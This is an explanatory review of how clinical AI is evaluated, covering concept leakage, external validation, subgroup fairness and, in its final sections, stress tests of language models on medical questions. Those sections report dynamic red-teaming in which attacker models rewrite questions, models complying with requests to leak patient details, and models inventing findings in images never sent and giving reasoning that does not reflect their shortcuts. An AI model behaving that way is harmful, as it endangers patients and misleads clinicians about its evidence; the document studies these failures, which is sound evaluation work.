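With a cut-off of 0.5, the "lung sign" score is correct for every patient. But the exact score also encodes which scanner was used, so the final step can use the scanner as a shortcut and predict risks of 0.94, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.06.

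*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a formula for detecting this, where I is mutual information and H is entropy, as in G-AUDIT:

concept-task leakage = max(0, [I(predicted concept; outcome) − I(true concept; outcome)] / H(outcome))

In the example, the true sign provides 0.28 bits of information about illness and the predicted score provides 0.46. Leakage is the difference divided by the outcome's entropy, which is 1 bit here, so it is 0.18. A related measure, inter-concept leakage, compares how much information two predicted concepts share with how much the true concepts share.

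*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed concept-task leakage for four designs. The standard bottleneck scored 0.05, two variants scored about 0.10 and 0.11, and ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low leakage score does not prove that the concepts explain the prediction. An evaluator should also change the concept scores and check that the prediction changes.

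*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends concept leakage, as its title indicates. If the list of concepts omits something clinically important, extra information in the concept scores can restore accuracy. But a clinician can then no longer tell from the concept names what the prediction is based on.

### Explanation or validation?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly, such as short scoring systems, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, so an added explanation must sometimes differ from the model, and users do not know when. Rudin also disputed that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the data are tables of meaningful variables.

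A partly transparent design can perform well. In *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025) trained one network on vital signs and another on clinical notes, then combined their predictions with a logistic regression. The combination had an AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.876 for the better network alone. For each patient, the regression shows exactly how much each network contributed to the combined prediction. The two networks are still opaque, so Rudin's objection still applies to them.

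Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot justify trust in a prediction for an individual patient. A heatmap shows which regions of an image influenced the prediction but not which features in those regions mattered, and readers tend to assume a plausible reason. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended relying on rigorous validation, much as doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms are only partly understood, and using explanations mainly to help developers find faults.

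The experiments with biased models and new hospitals support Ghassemi and colleagues' view of heatmaps. They are also compatible with the view of Rudin, who likewise distrusts explanations added to opaque models. But the first Epic Sepsis Model's poor results at other hospitals show that simple models need validation too. Validation can also miss problems, such as the scanner shortcut in hospital 1.

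In March 2026, Kelly, in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposed basing trust on three promises that a hospital can test:

| Promise | Evidence | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performance and calibration in the whole population | Results depart materially from those at deployment |
| Scope and equity | The same measures for each relevant patient group | One group's results depart materially |
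| Shift and uncertainty | Uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data, and the model can defer to staff | Uncertainty measures depart materially |

The developer supplies the evidence, and the hospital verifies it every year and after each update. A breach can lead to recalibration, retraining or suspension. Kelly thinks that explanations encourage clinicians to try a model, but that hospitals should use validation to decide whether to deploy it.

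The proposal makes trust depend on results that others can check, but it leaves much for the hospital to decide, and many of the measures have no accepted threshold. One suggested measure of uncertainty, negative log-likelihood, requires the patient's true outcome, so it cannot be used at the bedside to decide when a model should defer. The performance measures include AUROC and F1, on which a model can score well by using a shortcut, and none of the promises requires evidence that patients benefit.

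Explanations can help evaluators decide what to test during validation. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the biased model's heatmaps highlighted the bones. Clinicians diagnosing one patient at a time made little use of this, but an evaluator who saw the same pattern across hundreds of X-rays would have good reason to repeat the test within age groups.

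## Testing on degraded inputs, new hospitals and patient subgroups

Papers often use the word robustness for three different tests. An evaluator can damage the input, move the model to another hospital or a later year, or divide the test patients into groups. Each test reveals different failures:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged input | Whether blur, noise or missing values change the predictions for the same patients | Differences in who the patients are, and faults nobody thought to simulate |
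| External validation | The combined effect of real differences in patients, equipment and record-keeping | Which difference caused a change, and shortcuts that also work at the new hospital |
| Subgroup results | Failures in a recorded group that the average hides | Failures in groups that nobody recorded or that contain few cases |

### Damaging the input on purpose

A perturbation test runs the model on the same patients before and after a deliberate change to their data, so differences between patients cannot explain the result. It has five steps:

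1. List faults that happen in practice, such as blur from a moving patient, a loose ECG electrode or a late laboratory result. Repair logs and the staff who make the recordings are good sources.
2. Ask clinicians to set the severities. A mild fault might leave a recording readable, while a severe one would make them repeat it.
3. Apply each fault to the test patients without retraining the model or changing its threshold.
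4. For each fault and severity, compute AUROC, the calibration intercept and slope, and sensitivity and specificity.
5. Report the worst result beside the average.

Average accuracy over several kinds of input damage can hide a large drop on one of them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on everyday photographs. Its accuracy was 76% on the original photographs and averaged 25% over four kinds of damage: 61% after a change in brightness, 20% after pixelation, 10% after motion blur and 9% after a change in contrast.

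A model can learn that a missing lactate result is a good sign, because doctors tend to order the test, which can reveal poor circulation, for patients who worry them. When a laboratory analyser breaks down, however, the same test is missing for every patient for several hours, including the sickest, and deleting values at random does not imitate this.

Damage to inputs can also affect some patients more than others. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) examined software that rebuilds medical images before a classifier reads them. Most differences in error rates between groups hardly changed, but the median gap between the sexes grew by 24%, partly because it was small to begin with.

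### A threshold that fails after a move

Suppose a model is well calibrated at its home hospital, where it sorts 1,000 patients into four risk levels and staff act at a risk of 0.15. A second hospital has the same mix of patients, but its laboratory analyser reads slightly high, which doubles the odds that the model computes for everyone:

| Patients | With the outcome | Risk at home | Risk after the move |
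|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 300 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The order of the patients has not changed, but the 300 patients in the second row are now above the threshold:

| | Home | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.69 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.90 |
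| Specificity | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| False alarms | 140 | 410 |
| Net benefit at 0.15 | 0.035 | 0.018 |

False alarms almost triple. The model also finds 30 more cases, but with nine more false alarms for each. At a threshold of 0.15, only 5.7 false alarms per extra case are acceptable, so net benefit halves. The problem is simple to fix here, because subtracting 0.69 from every patient's log-odds, or raising the threshold to 0.26, flags the original 200 patients again.

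Performance can fall further when a model is tested on real data from a new hospital. In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on four pathology encoders to sort breast tissue slides into benign, atypical and malignant. Atypical tissue is abnormal but not cancerous, and finding it can lead to surgery. They set a threshold that caught at least 94% of atypical and malignant slides in the original data, then applied it to 118 slides from a hospital in Granada.

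The average AUROC for the three classes fell only slightly, from 0.86–0.88 to 0.82–0.86 depending on the encoder, and sensitivity stayed about the same. But specificity fell from 0.48–0.53 to 0.00–0.07, so the classifiers flagged almost every benign slide. For the one encoder tested on a second outside collection, specificity fell from 0.50 to 0.22.

Resetting the threshold on 100 local slides did not restore the original performance, because the model also ranked slides less accurately. In Granada, the AUROC for benign against atypical slides was 0.45 to 0.60, compared with the 0.77 to 0.83 expected from the case mix alone. The three-class average did not show this drop. Only 15 of the Granada slides were atypical, so the new AUROC is imprecise, but the loss of specificity on 50 benign slides is too large to be due to chance. A separate classifier distinguished the two sources perfectly,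 even from patches of fat, which suggests that differences in how the hospitals prepared or scanned the slides caused the shift.

Specificity often falls more than sensitivity when a model is tested on outside data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports specificity losses of up to 24% on such data, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most validations.

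### What external validations have found

An external validation can test a model on patients from a different place, a different time or both. For example, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes an early-warning score that researchers tested on past admissions at 21 hospitals and then on new admissions in 2023 and 2024.

External validation is still uncommon. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care, only 84 of which included one. On external validation, AUROC fell by 0.037 on average (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052), and by more than 0.05 in about half the cases. In individual studies, the change ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140. These results may not represent hospitals in general, since 83% of the validated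 studies used one or both of the same two American datasets.

Testing at only one outside hospital can also be misleading. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* lists a model with an AUROC of 0.720 on internal data, 0.577 in one outside group of patients and 0.798 in another. Of the eight studies in its comparison that used outside data, only two reported more about calibration than a single summary score.

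An evaluator with data from many hospitals can estimate how much calibration varies between them. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) recommends MIX-C, a method that draws a calibration curve for each hospital and an overall curve, with a band showing where a new hospital's curve would probably lie.

A model may perform worse in external validation than its developer reports. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a pooled AUROC of 0.76 for Epic's end-of-life index, compared with 0.89 in Epic's own data. For a model that predicts missed appointments, the pooled AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.77 in Epic's data.

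### An ECG model at three new sites

Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, report a fuller validation than most. Their model looks for a reduced ejection fraction, meaning that the heart's main chamber pumps out no more than 40% of its blood with each beat. They trained it on 10,142 patients from seven sites in three US health systems. They then tested it on other patients from those seven sites and on patients from three new sites, one in each system, using a threshold of 0.45 that they had fixed in advance:

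| | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,295 | 4,092 |
| With reduced ejection fraction | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| AUROC (95% interval) | 0.880 (0.859–0.897) | 0.878 (0.858–0.894) |
| Sensitivity | 82.9% | 81.2% |
| Specificity | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 28.7% | 29.1% |

At the new sites, the model flagged about 1,000 patients, of whom about 290 had the condition, and missed another 67 who had it. At thresholds from 5% to 16%, using the model to decide whom to refer for an ultrasound had a higher net benefit than referring everyone or no one.

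The predicted risks themselves were far too high. They averaged 28.4%, and their Brier score of 0.121 was worse than the 0.080 that a fixed risk of 8.7% for every patient would achieve. The move did not cause this bias. During training, the researchers had given extra weight to patients with the condition, which inflates predicted risks. They corrected it with Platt scaling, which fits two constants, a and b:

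recalibrated logit = a + b × original logit

They fitted the constants on patients from the familiar sites, then applied them at the new ones. The average risk dropped to 8.6% and the Brier score to 0.061. AUROC and the list of flagged patients stayed the same, because the threshold moved with the risks.

AUROC differed between the three sites (0.917, 0.873 and 0.836), which the pooled result does not show. The gap between the best and worst sites has a rough 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.14, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity also varied, from 89% in patients under 60 to 72% in those over 75 and 57% in patients with heart muscle disease.

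The study comes from Walkky, the model's developer. The new sites belonged to health systems that had supplied training data, so they may share equipment and habits with the training sites. Every patient had had an ultrasound, usually because a doctor saw a reason for one. In a population where 4% have the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of only about 15%.

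### Models that differ only by chance

A successful validation applies only to the trained model that was tested. Retraining can produce another model with the same test score that behaves differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that score equally well on ordinary test data. In such a procedure, relying on a cue makes little difference to the score, so a chance detail such as the random seed can determine how much the model uses it. The scanner shortcut in hospital 1 is different because combining the scanner with the lung sign improved the test score, so training would tend to favour it.

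D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random seed for the last stage of training. The copies' AUROCs varied more on 287 images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on 3,712 ordinary test images, and the smaller sample did not readily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two copies had nearly identical calibration for each of four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration for the new one.

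A similar experiment with a model for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. The copies' accuracy varied more than chance would predict for one of four skin types (p = 0.03), which is not convincing after four tests.

A third experiment perturbed the inputs to a model that predicted acute kidney injury within 48 hours from hospital records. Fifteen versions of the model, with different random seeds or types of network unit, scored similarly on ordinary test data. The researchers shifted the recorded time of day, then also removed all blood tests outside a basic panel. Performance fell, and the versions' scores spread further apart. Even between two versions that differed only in their seed, the decisions altered by these input changes were mostly for different patients or different times.

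Some of this drop is expected, since the missing blood tests contain information about the patient. But a version trained without time stamps did equally well on the ordinary test data, so the model did not need to rely on them.

Hernandez and colleagues' more recent results fit the same pattern. They trained their classifiers three times for each encoder. With the Prov-GigaPath encoder, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.01 on the home data and 0.09 on the Granada data, while that of AUROC was at most 0.02 on both. The runs may also have differed in how the researchers divided the training patients, and the Granada sample was small, so the random seed is not the only possible cause of the variation.

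A hospital should therefore test the exact version it will run, and test again after each update. A developer can train several copies and use the perturbation tests to choose between them. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging the copies may not work better than choosing one carefully.

### Groups hidden inside a label

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) examines subgroups of patients who share a single label. In a public chest X-ray collection, the label for a collapsed lung covers both patients who already have a chest drain and untreated patients. A model trained on this collection had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Untreated patients are in the most danger, but 80% of the cases had drains, so the overall score mostly reflected patients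 whose doctors had already found the problem.

The researchers tried three ways of finding such groups:

- Label finer groups in advance. A model for hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98% of all fractures, but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. This method depends on someone thinking of the right groups.
- Review the errors. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no drain. Rare groups are easy to overlook this way.
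- Cluster the representations and compare error rates. Of the collapsed lungs in a cluster with many errors, 17% had a drain, compared with 84% in a cluster with few. On X-rays of bones and joints, the clusters did not separate the known groups.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such failures may occur because training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation. Subtle differences in how an image was made may then not form clusters, even when they cause errors. Networks do not always ignore such variation, as the pathology encoders that preserved hospital signatures show. Splitting results by recorded attributes cannot find the affected groups either, because hospital records rarely describe these subtle differences. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a method for when the data needed to define the groups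 are missing.

### When a group is too small for a verdict

Even a correctly identified group may contain too few cases to judge. The table shows the ECG model's sensitivity at the new sites, with case counts derived from Ozek and colleagues' percentages and exact 95% confidence intervals added:

| Group | Patients | Cases | Cases found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, non-Hispanic | 2,548 | 209 | 162 | 78% | 71–83% |
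| Black | 442 | 57 | 50 | 88% | 76–95% |
| Asian | 125 | 7 | 7 | 100% | 59–100% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 46 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 48–100% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 11 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 3–100% |

The model found all seven Asian patients with the condition, but a model that misses four in ten could also produce that result. Estimating a sensitivity of about 81% to within five percentage points takes roughly 240 cases. At the 5.6% prevalence in this group, an evaluator would need more than 4,200 Asian patients, about as many patients as the whole validation included. Even the comparison between Black and White patients is uncertain, because the interval for the ten-point difference runs from about zero to 20 points.

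Nobody knows yet how well the model works for the three smallest groups. Pooling data from several hospitals or years can supply more cases, provided that the evaluator also checks whether results differ between those hospitals or years.

Calibration estimates from small samples can be even less certain. In *Preoperative MRI features and clinical factors for predicting early recurrence*, a liver cancer model had an AUROC of 0.978 among 62 outside patients, but the 95% interval for its calibration slope ran from 1.9 to 46. Estimates can also be imprecise when a study meets its calculated minimum sample size. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of children with Kawasaki disease, calculated that it needed 330 patients and 33 events. It had 443 patients and 43 events, but the interval for its AUROC still ran from 0.61 to 0.77.

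### Fairness at home and elsewhere

Developers can train a model to have similar error rates across patient groups, but the rates may not stay similar on data from elsewhere. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang et al., 2024) tests this with 3,456 chest X-ray models trained on data from Boston, some using methods designed to equalise errors. It measures the gap between groups in the share of ill patients missed, first on the Boston data and then on five other datasets.

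Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness transferred much less reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of finding and demographic attribute, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was positive but weak. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs across age groups, and −0.50 for collapsed lungs across groups defined by sex and race.

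A model trained on Stanford data to recognise X-rays with no findings wrongly cleared ill men and women at almost the same rate on Stanford patients. On Boston patients, the rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 higher for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points between the sexes.

Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a model using only data from the training source. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and demographic attribute, choosing the model whose representation encoded the least demographic information led, on average, to smaller fairness gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the source data. Training methods that remove demographic information from the representation also transferred best to the outside datasets.

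*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing this information can create new bias. If a disease is more common in men, even a perfect disease score helps predict sex, so removing everything that predicts sex also removes some information about the disease. In one experiment, the researchers deleted half the images of women that showed fluid in the lungs, which left fluid in 21% of women's test images and 31% of men's. Training and test data had the same imbalance, so the experiment does not contradict the results on transfer. It gives evaluators a reason to check disease detection in each group after any such correction.

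Equalising errors between groups can also make calibration less equal. For the "no finding" label, Yang and colleagues found that models with smaller error gaps had larger calibration gaps. An evaluator should therefore measure both gaps again at each new hospital.

### Should a model work everywhere?

Developers can reasonably object that no model will work in every hospital, because patients, equipment and treatment differ. Lee, In and colleagues (2026) largely agree in *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*. Of the 59 publications they reviewed on models for lung complications around surgery, only nine reported a test at another institution. They expect hospitals to benefit sooner from models developed or adapted locally than from direct, widespread deployment.

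Rockenschaub and colleagues want models judged across a range of hospitals, but accept an exception for a model built only for its own hospital. Testing across hospitals is compatible with local validation, because results from many hospitals show a buyer how much performance varies and a local validation shows where the buyer's own hospital falls in that range.

Local validation can also show the thresholds at which a model is worth using. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) took a diabetes model from one US health survey and tested it on another, where it overestimated high risks. Its net benefit was positive at thresholds from 10% to about 18% but negative above that, where screening nobody would have been better.

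Recalibrating a model on data from its home hospital may not correct its predictions elsewhere. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) recalibrated a model that predicts death in intensive care this way, which brought the calibration slope at the home hospital to between 0.90 and 0.98. On outside data the slope was 0.72, so the predictions were again too extreme. The ECG model's correction probably transferred better because it removed a bias that came from training and was the same at every site.

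Recalibrating a model on too few local patients can make its calibration worse. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) used simulations in which the true risks were known. For models trained on 500 patients, recalibrating on another 100 made calibration worse. In one case with an outcome rate of 10%, the average error in predicted risk rose from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain only about ten cases, too few to estimate the correction reliably. With 500 local patients, adjusting the intercept, or both the intercept and slope, left calibration about the same or slightly better. The gains were large only for models that had been poorly calibrated. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, did worst at both sample sizes.

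A hospital should therefore test the unchanged model first and recalibrate it only if the local data show a clear need. It should then check the recalibrated model on patients whose data it did not use for recalibration. If AUROC has dropped, as it did for benign and atypical slides in Granada, recalibration is not enough, and the hospital needs a retrained model or a different one.

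## Stress-testing language models on clinical questions

Recalibration requires a predicted risk, which language models that answer clinical questions usually don't give. Developers instead report accuracy on exam questions, often from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Exam accuracy serves as the summary metric for these models, as AUROC does for risk models. It averages over a fixed set of cases and does not show whether the model used the medical evidence or some cue in the question. An X-ray classifier can similarly score well by recognising which scanner took the image.

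Exam scores are also close to the maximum. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored highest on licensing exam questions, answering 97.4% correctly. But GPT scored highest in open-ended conversations meant to resemble real care, with 88.0%, ahead of Gemini (79.3%) and Claude (77.0%).

An exam question usually supplies the whole case at once, which makes it easier than the start of a real consultation. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports a test of 21 models on 29 written cases. Every model failed more than 80% of the time at differential diagnosis (listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms). For the final diagnosis, failure rates were below 40%.

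The companies behind the most widely used language models do not release the models' weights, so a hospital cannot fit a probe or train a sparse autoencoder on their representations. It can still change a question and check whether the answer changes as it should. Evaluators call this a stress test, and it works like the perturbation tests and counterfactual edits for image models.

### Changing one part of a question at a time

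In September 2025, a group of researchers published a set of stress tests for multiple-choice questions that come with an image. They took the questions from two medical journals, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), and made these changes:

1. Remove the image and keep the text.
2. Put the answer options in a new random order.
3. Replace some or all of the wrong options.
4. Swap the image for one that makes a different option correct.

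They also read the models' written reasoning. For a stricter version of the first test, they picked out 175 NEJM questions that seemed impossible to answer without the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without it:

| Model | JAMA, with | JAMA, without | NEJM, with | NEJM, without | 175 questions, with | 175 questions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
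| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 | 78.4 | 75.9 | 66.5 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

GPT-5 lost less than four percentage points on the JAMA questions, so a high score on them is poor evidence that a model can read images. On the 175 selected questions, it lost far more but still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing at random among five options.

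The changes to the answer options help to explain why. These are GPT-5's results on the same 175 questions:

| Answer options | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| New order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| One wrong option replaced by "unknown" | 42.9% | 71.7% |
| One wrong option replaced | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two replaced | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three replaced | 24.3% | 86.3% |
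| All four replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without the image, accuracy fell to chance as the original wrong options were replaced, apparently because GPT-5 had been ruling some of them out from the text alone. With the image, accuracy rose to 90.9%, presumably because the new options looked less like the condition in the picture. The gap between accuracy with and without the image grew from 29 to 71 points, so GPT-5 does use images when it has them.

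The effect of reordering is less certain. After reordering, GPT-5 answered ten fewer questions correctly without the image and eight more with it. If more than about 26 of the 175 answers switched between right and wrong, a net loss of ten could easily be due to chance. The gain from "unknown" doesn't indicate a fault, because anyone who rules out an empty option has fewer left to choose from.

When the researchers swapped the images in 40 questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They see this as a sign that models rely on learned associations between images and answers.

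However, GPT-5 must have used the images on at least some questions. A model that ignored them would repeat its original answers after the swap, so it would be right only on the questions it had previously got wrong, at most 16.7% of the total. GPT-5 was right 51.7% of the time, so it switched from the old correct answer to the new one on at least 14 of the 40 questions.

### Guessing, memory and harder images

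A model can beat chance without an image by using base rates. If the text describes an elderly smoker with weight loss, some diagnoses are more likely than others, and a doctor would also guess one of those. An evaluator could ask clinicians to answer the same questions from the text alone to find out how much of the 37.7% is sensible guessing.

The model may also have seen the questions and answers during training, because both journals publish them. New or private questions are the best protection against this. For the 175 NEJM questions, memorization seems a weak explanation. The researchers replaced all four wrong answers but kept the correct one, so a model that remembered it should have chosen it, yet GPT-5 scored exactly at chance.

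Accuracy may also fall after the image swap because the substitute images are harder to read, or because the text still fits the original diagnosis better. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 41.7% after the swap, so the new images were not harder for every model, but the difference is only two questions. A better control would be a second image of the original condition, matched for difficulty. If accuracy fell just as far with that image, the model would be having trouble with unfamiliar images in general, whatever answer they support. Clinicians should also answer the swapped questions to confirm that the new answers are correct.

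GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images, far below chance, because it often declined to choose an answer and the scoring counted a refusal as an error. If a patient's X-ray has failed to upload, declining is the safer behaviour. GPT-5 got 66 of the 175 questions right without the image, and most or all of its other 109 responses would have been wrong diagnoses. An evaluator should count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, both with and without the image, since a model that also refuses when the image is present is of little use.

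### Newer models and images that were never sent

Newer versions have replaced all five of those models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested a later group that included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked the models questions about images in 20 categories, medical and general, without attaching the images. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions typical of benchmark tests raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

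The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of image, such as an ECG or a photograph of skin, without attaching the image, and repeated this 200 times for each kind. The model often answered "normal", but it diagnosed disease more often, including heart attacks and melanoma. According to The Decoder, software that passes images to a model automatically may have no easy way to verify that they arrived, so a failed upload could lead to an urgent recommendation for a condition the patient does not have.

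Asadi and colleagues also compared accuracy on six benchmarks, three of them medical:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without images, four models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer this way. But the ratio of accuracy without images to accuracy with them depends heavily on the choice of questions. In the earlier results for GPT-5, it is 0.96 on the JAMA questions, 0.84 on NEJM and 0.57 on the 175 selected questions. The ratio also includes lucky guesses. Subtracting the 20% expected by chance from both accuracies lowers it from 0.57 to 0.38 on the selected questions.

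Researchers trained a small text-only language model on the public part of ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, to test how well it could answer without the images. On the held-out test questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model was released a year before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions. The trained model must have learned regularities in how the benchmark's questions and answers are written. A high score on ReXVQA therefore doesn't prove that a model can read X-rays, although this result doesn't establish that the larger models used the same regularities.

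The wording of the prompt also affects performance. GPT-5.1 did worse when researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they didn't mention the missing image. Evaluators who use only the prompt that discloses the missing image will underestimate how many questions a model can answer from text.

Progress since the 2025 tests is uneven. Exam accuracy has risen, but Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model could describe missing images more often than older versions did. Their experiments did not establish whether newer models handle swapped images better. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found a similar gap between text and image performance in ten models answering questions about low back pain, with 88.4% accuracy on text but poor diagnostic scores on images in a small exploratory test.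 *AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem* (Van Oyen, October 2026) reported that current frontier models still had safety gaps on a benchmark from the company Cortico Health.

### Whether the written reasoning explains the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. As with heatmaps, the evaluator has to test whether this explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer before relying on it when the model's internals are closed.

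In the 2025 stress tests, some samples of this reasoning supported correct answers with findings that were not in the image. When a model misread an image at the start, later steps tended to build on the mistake instead of correcting it. Some models described one region of the image after another without using the descriptions to choose an answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on the NEJM questions for every model except o4-mini.

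When a model reasons about a missing image, it describes evidence that doesn't exist. Its reasoning could still be faithful, in the narrow sense of reflecting how it reached its answer, if it first invented a finding and then derived the answer from it. But Asadi and colleagues observed that the models often seemed to reach an answer through a shortcut and then describe an image that would justify it. A reader could not have distinguished this text from reasoning about real images.

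An evaluator can test faithfulness by intervening, in two ways:

- Remove or alter a finding that the reasoning relies on, such as a broken rib. If the model still reports the broken rib and gives the same answer, it did not get the finding from the image.
- Add an irrelevant cue, such as a note that the head of department favours option B. If the answer changes to B and the reasoning mentions only laboratory results, the reasoning has left out the cause.

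Each version needs several runs, because a language model can give different answers to an identical question.

Unfaithful reasoning may still improve the answers. In the back pain study, the version of Qwen3 that reasons at length made serious errors in 1.64% of text answers, compared with 4.91% for the base version. Evaluators should measure that benefit by the answers, not by how convincing the reasoning sounds.

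### Attacks that adapt to the model

Developers can train a model on any fixed set of stress tests once it is public. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, use other language models to write new tests as they go. This is dynamic red-teaming, where red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. For exam questions it works as follows:

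1. Ask the model MedQA questions and keep 100 that it answers correctly.
2. Let an attacking model alter a question using one or more of six permitted methods, such as adding irrelevant details, adding options or inserting an impossible temperature.
3. If the answer is still correct, try another alteration, for up to five rounds.
4. Count the questions on which the model eventually fails.

The researchers tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma. They applied related methods to other risks, with one model fewer:

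| Test | Cases | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Altered exam questions, up to five rounds | 100 per model | 94% (median) |
| Altered open-ended questions, one attempt, six best models | 192 | 76% |
| Requests that would breach patient confidentiality | 81 | 86% |
| The same requests with a warning about privacy law | 81 | 67% |
| A sentence inviting a biased judgement | 415 | 81% |
| Prompts known to cause false statements | 131 | 74% |

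The 94% is the share of questions that models got wrong in at least one round of attack, not the share of slightly reworded questions they got wrong. The attacker stops at the first success, so failures add up over the rounds. A model with an independent 43% chance of failing each attempt would fail at least once in five attempts 94% of the time. Even o4-mini, the most robust model, failed on 69% of its questions.

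Some alterations also make the task harder. One method inverts the question, for example by asking which treatments are *not* the best. With five options, the model must select all four others, and a partly correct selection counts as wrong. A model that judged each option correctly 90% of the time would get the full set right only 59% of the time. Physicians who checked samples of the altered questions found 96% of the inverted questions valid, but only 86% of those with added options, so faulty questions probably caused some of the recorded failures.

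The open-ended questions came from HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which physicians supplied marking criteria. The attacker chose a criterion that the model had met and rewrote the question once to make the model miss it. A single rewrite is closer to one difficult conversation, and the failure rate was still 76%. Before the attack, o3 was the best model but met only 42% of the weighted criteria. It was no more robust to the attack than the other five models.

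The first privacy result is the easiest to interpret because the test involved no attack. Models did what the user asked, such as writing a message that disclosed a patient's details to someone with no right to them. The prompts told the models to produce only the text, without comments, but removing that instruction lowered the failure rate only from 86% to 84%. Explicit warnings helped more, but models still leaked information in two thirds of the requests.

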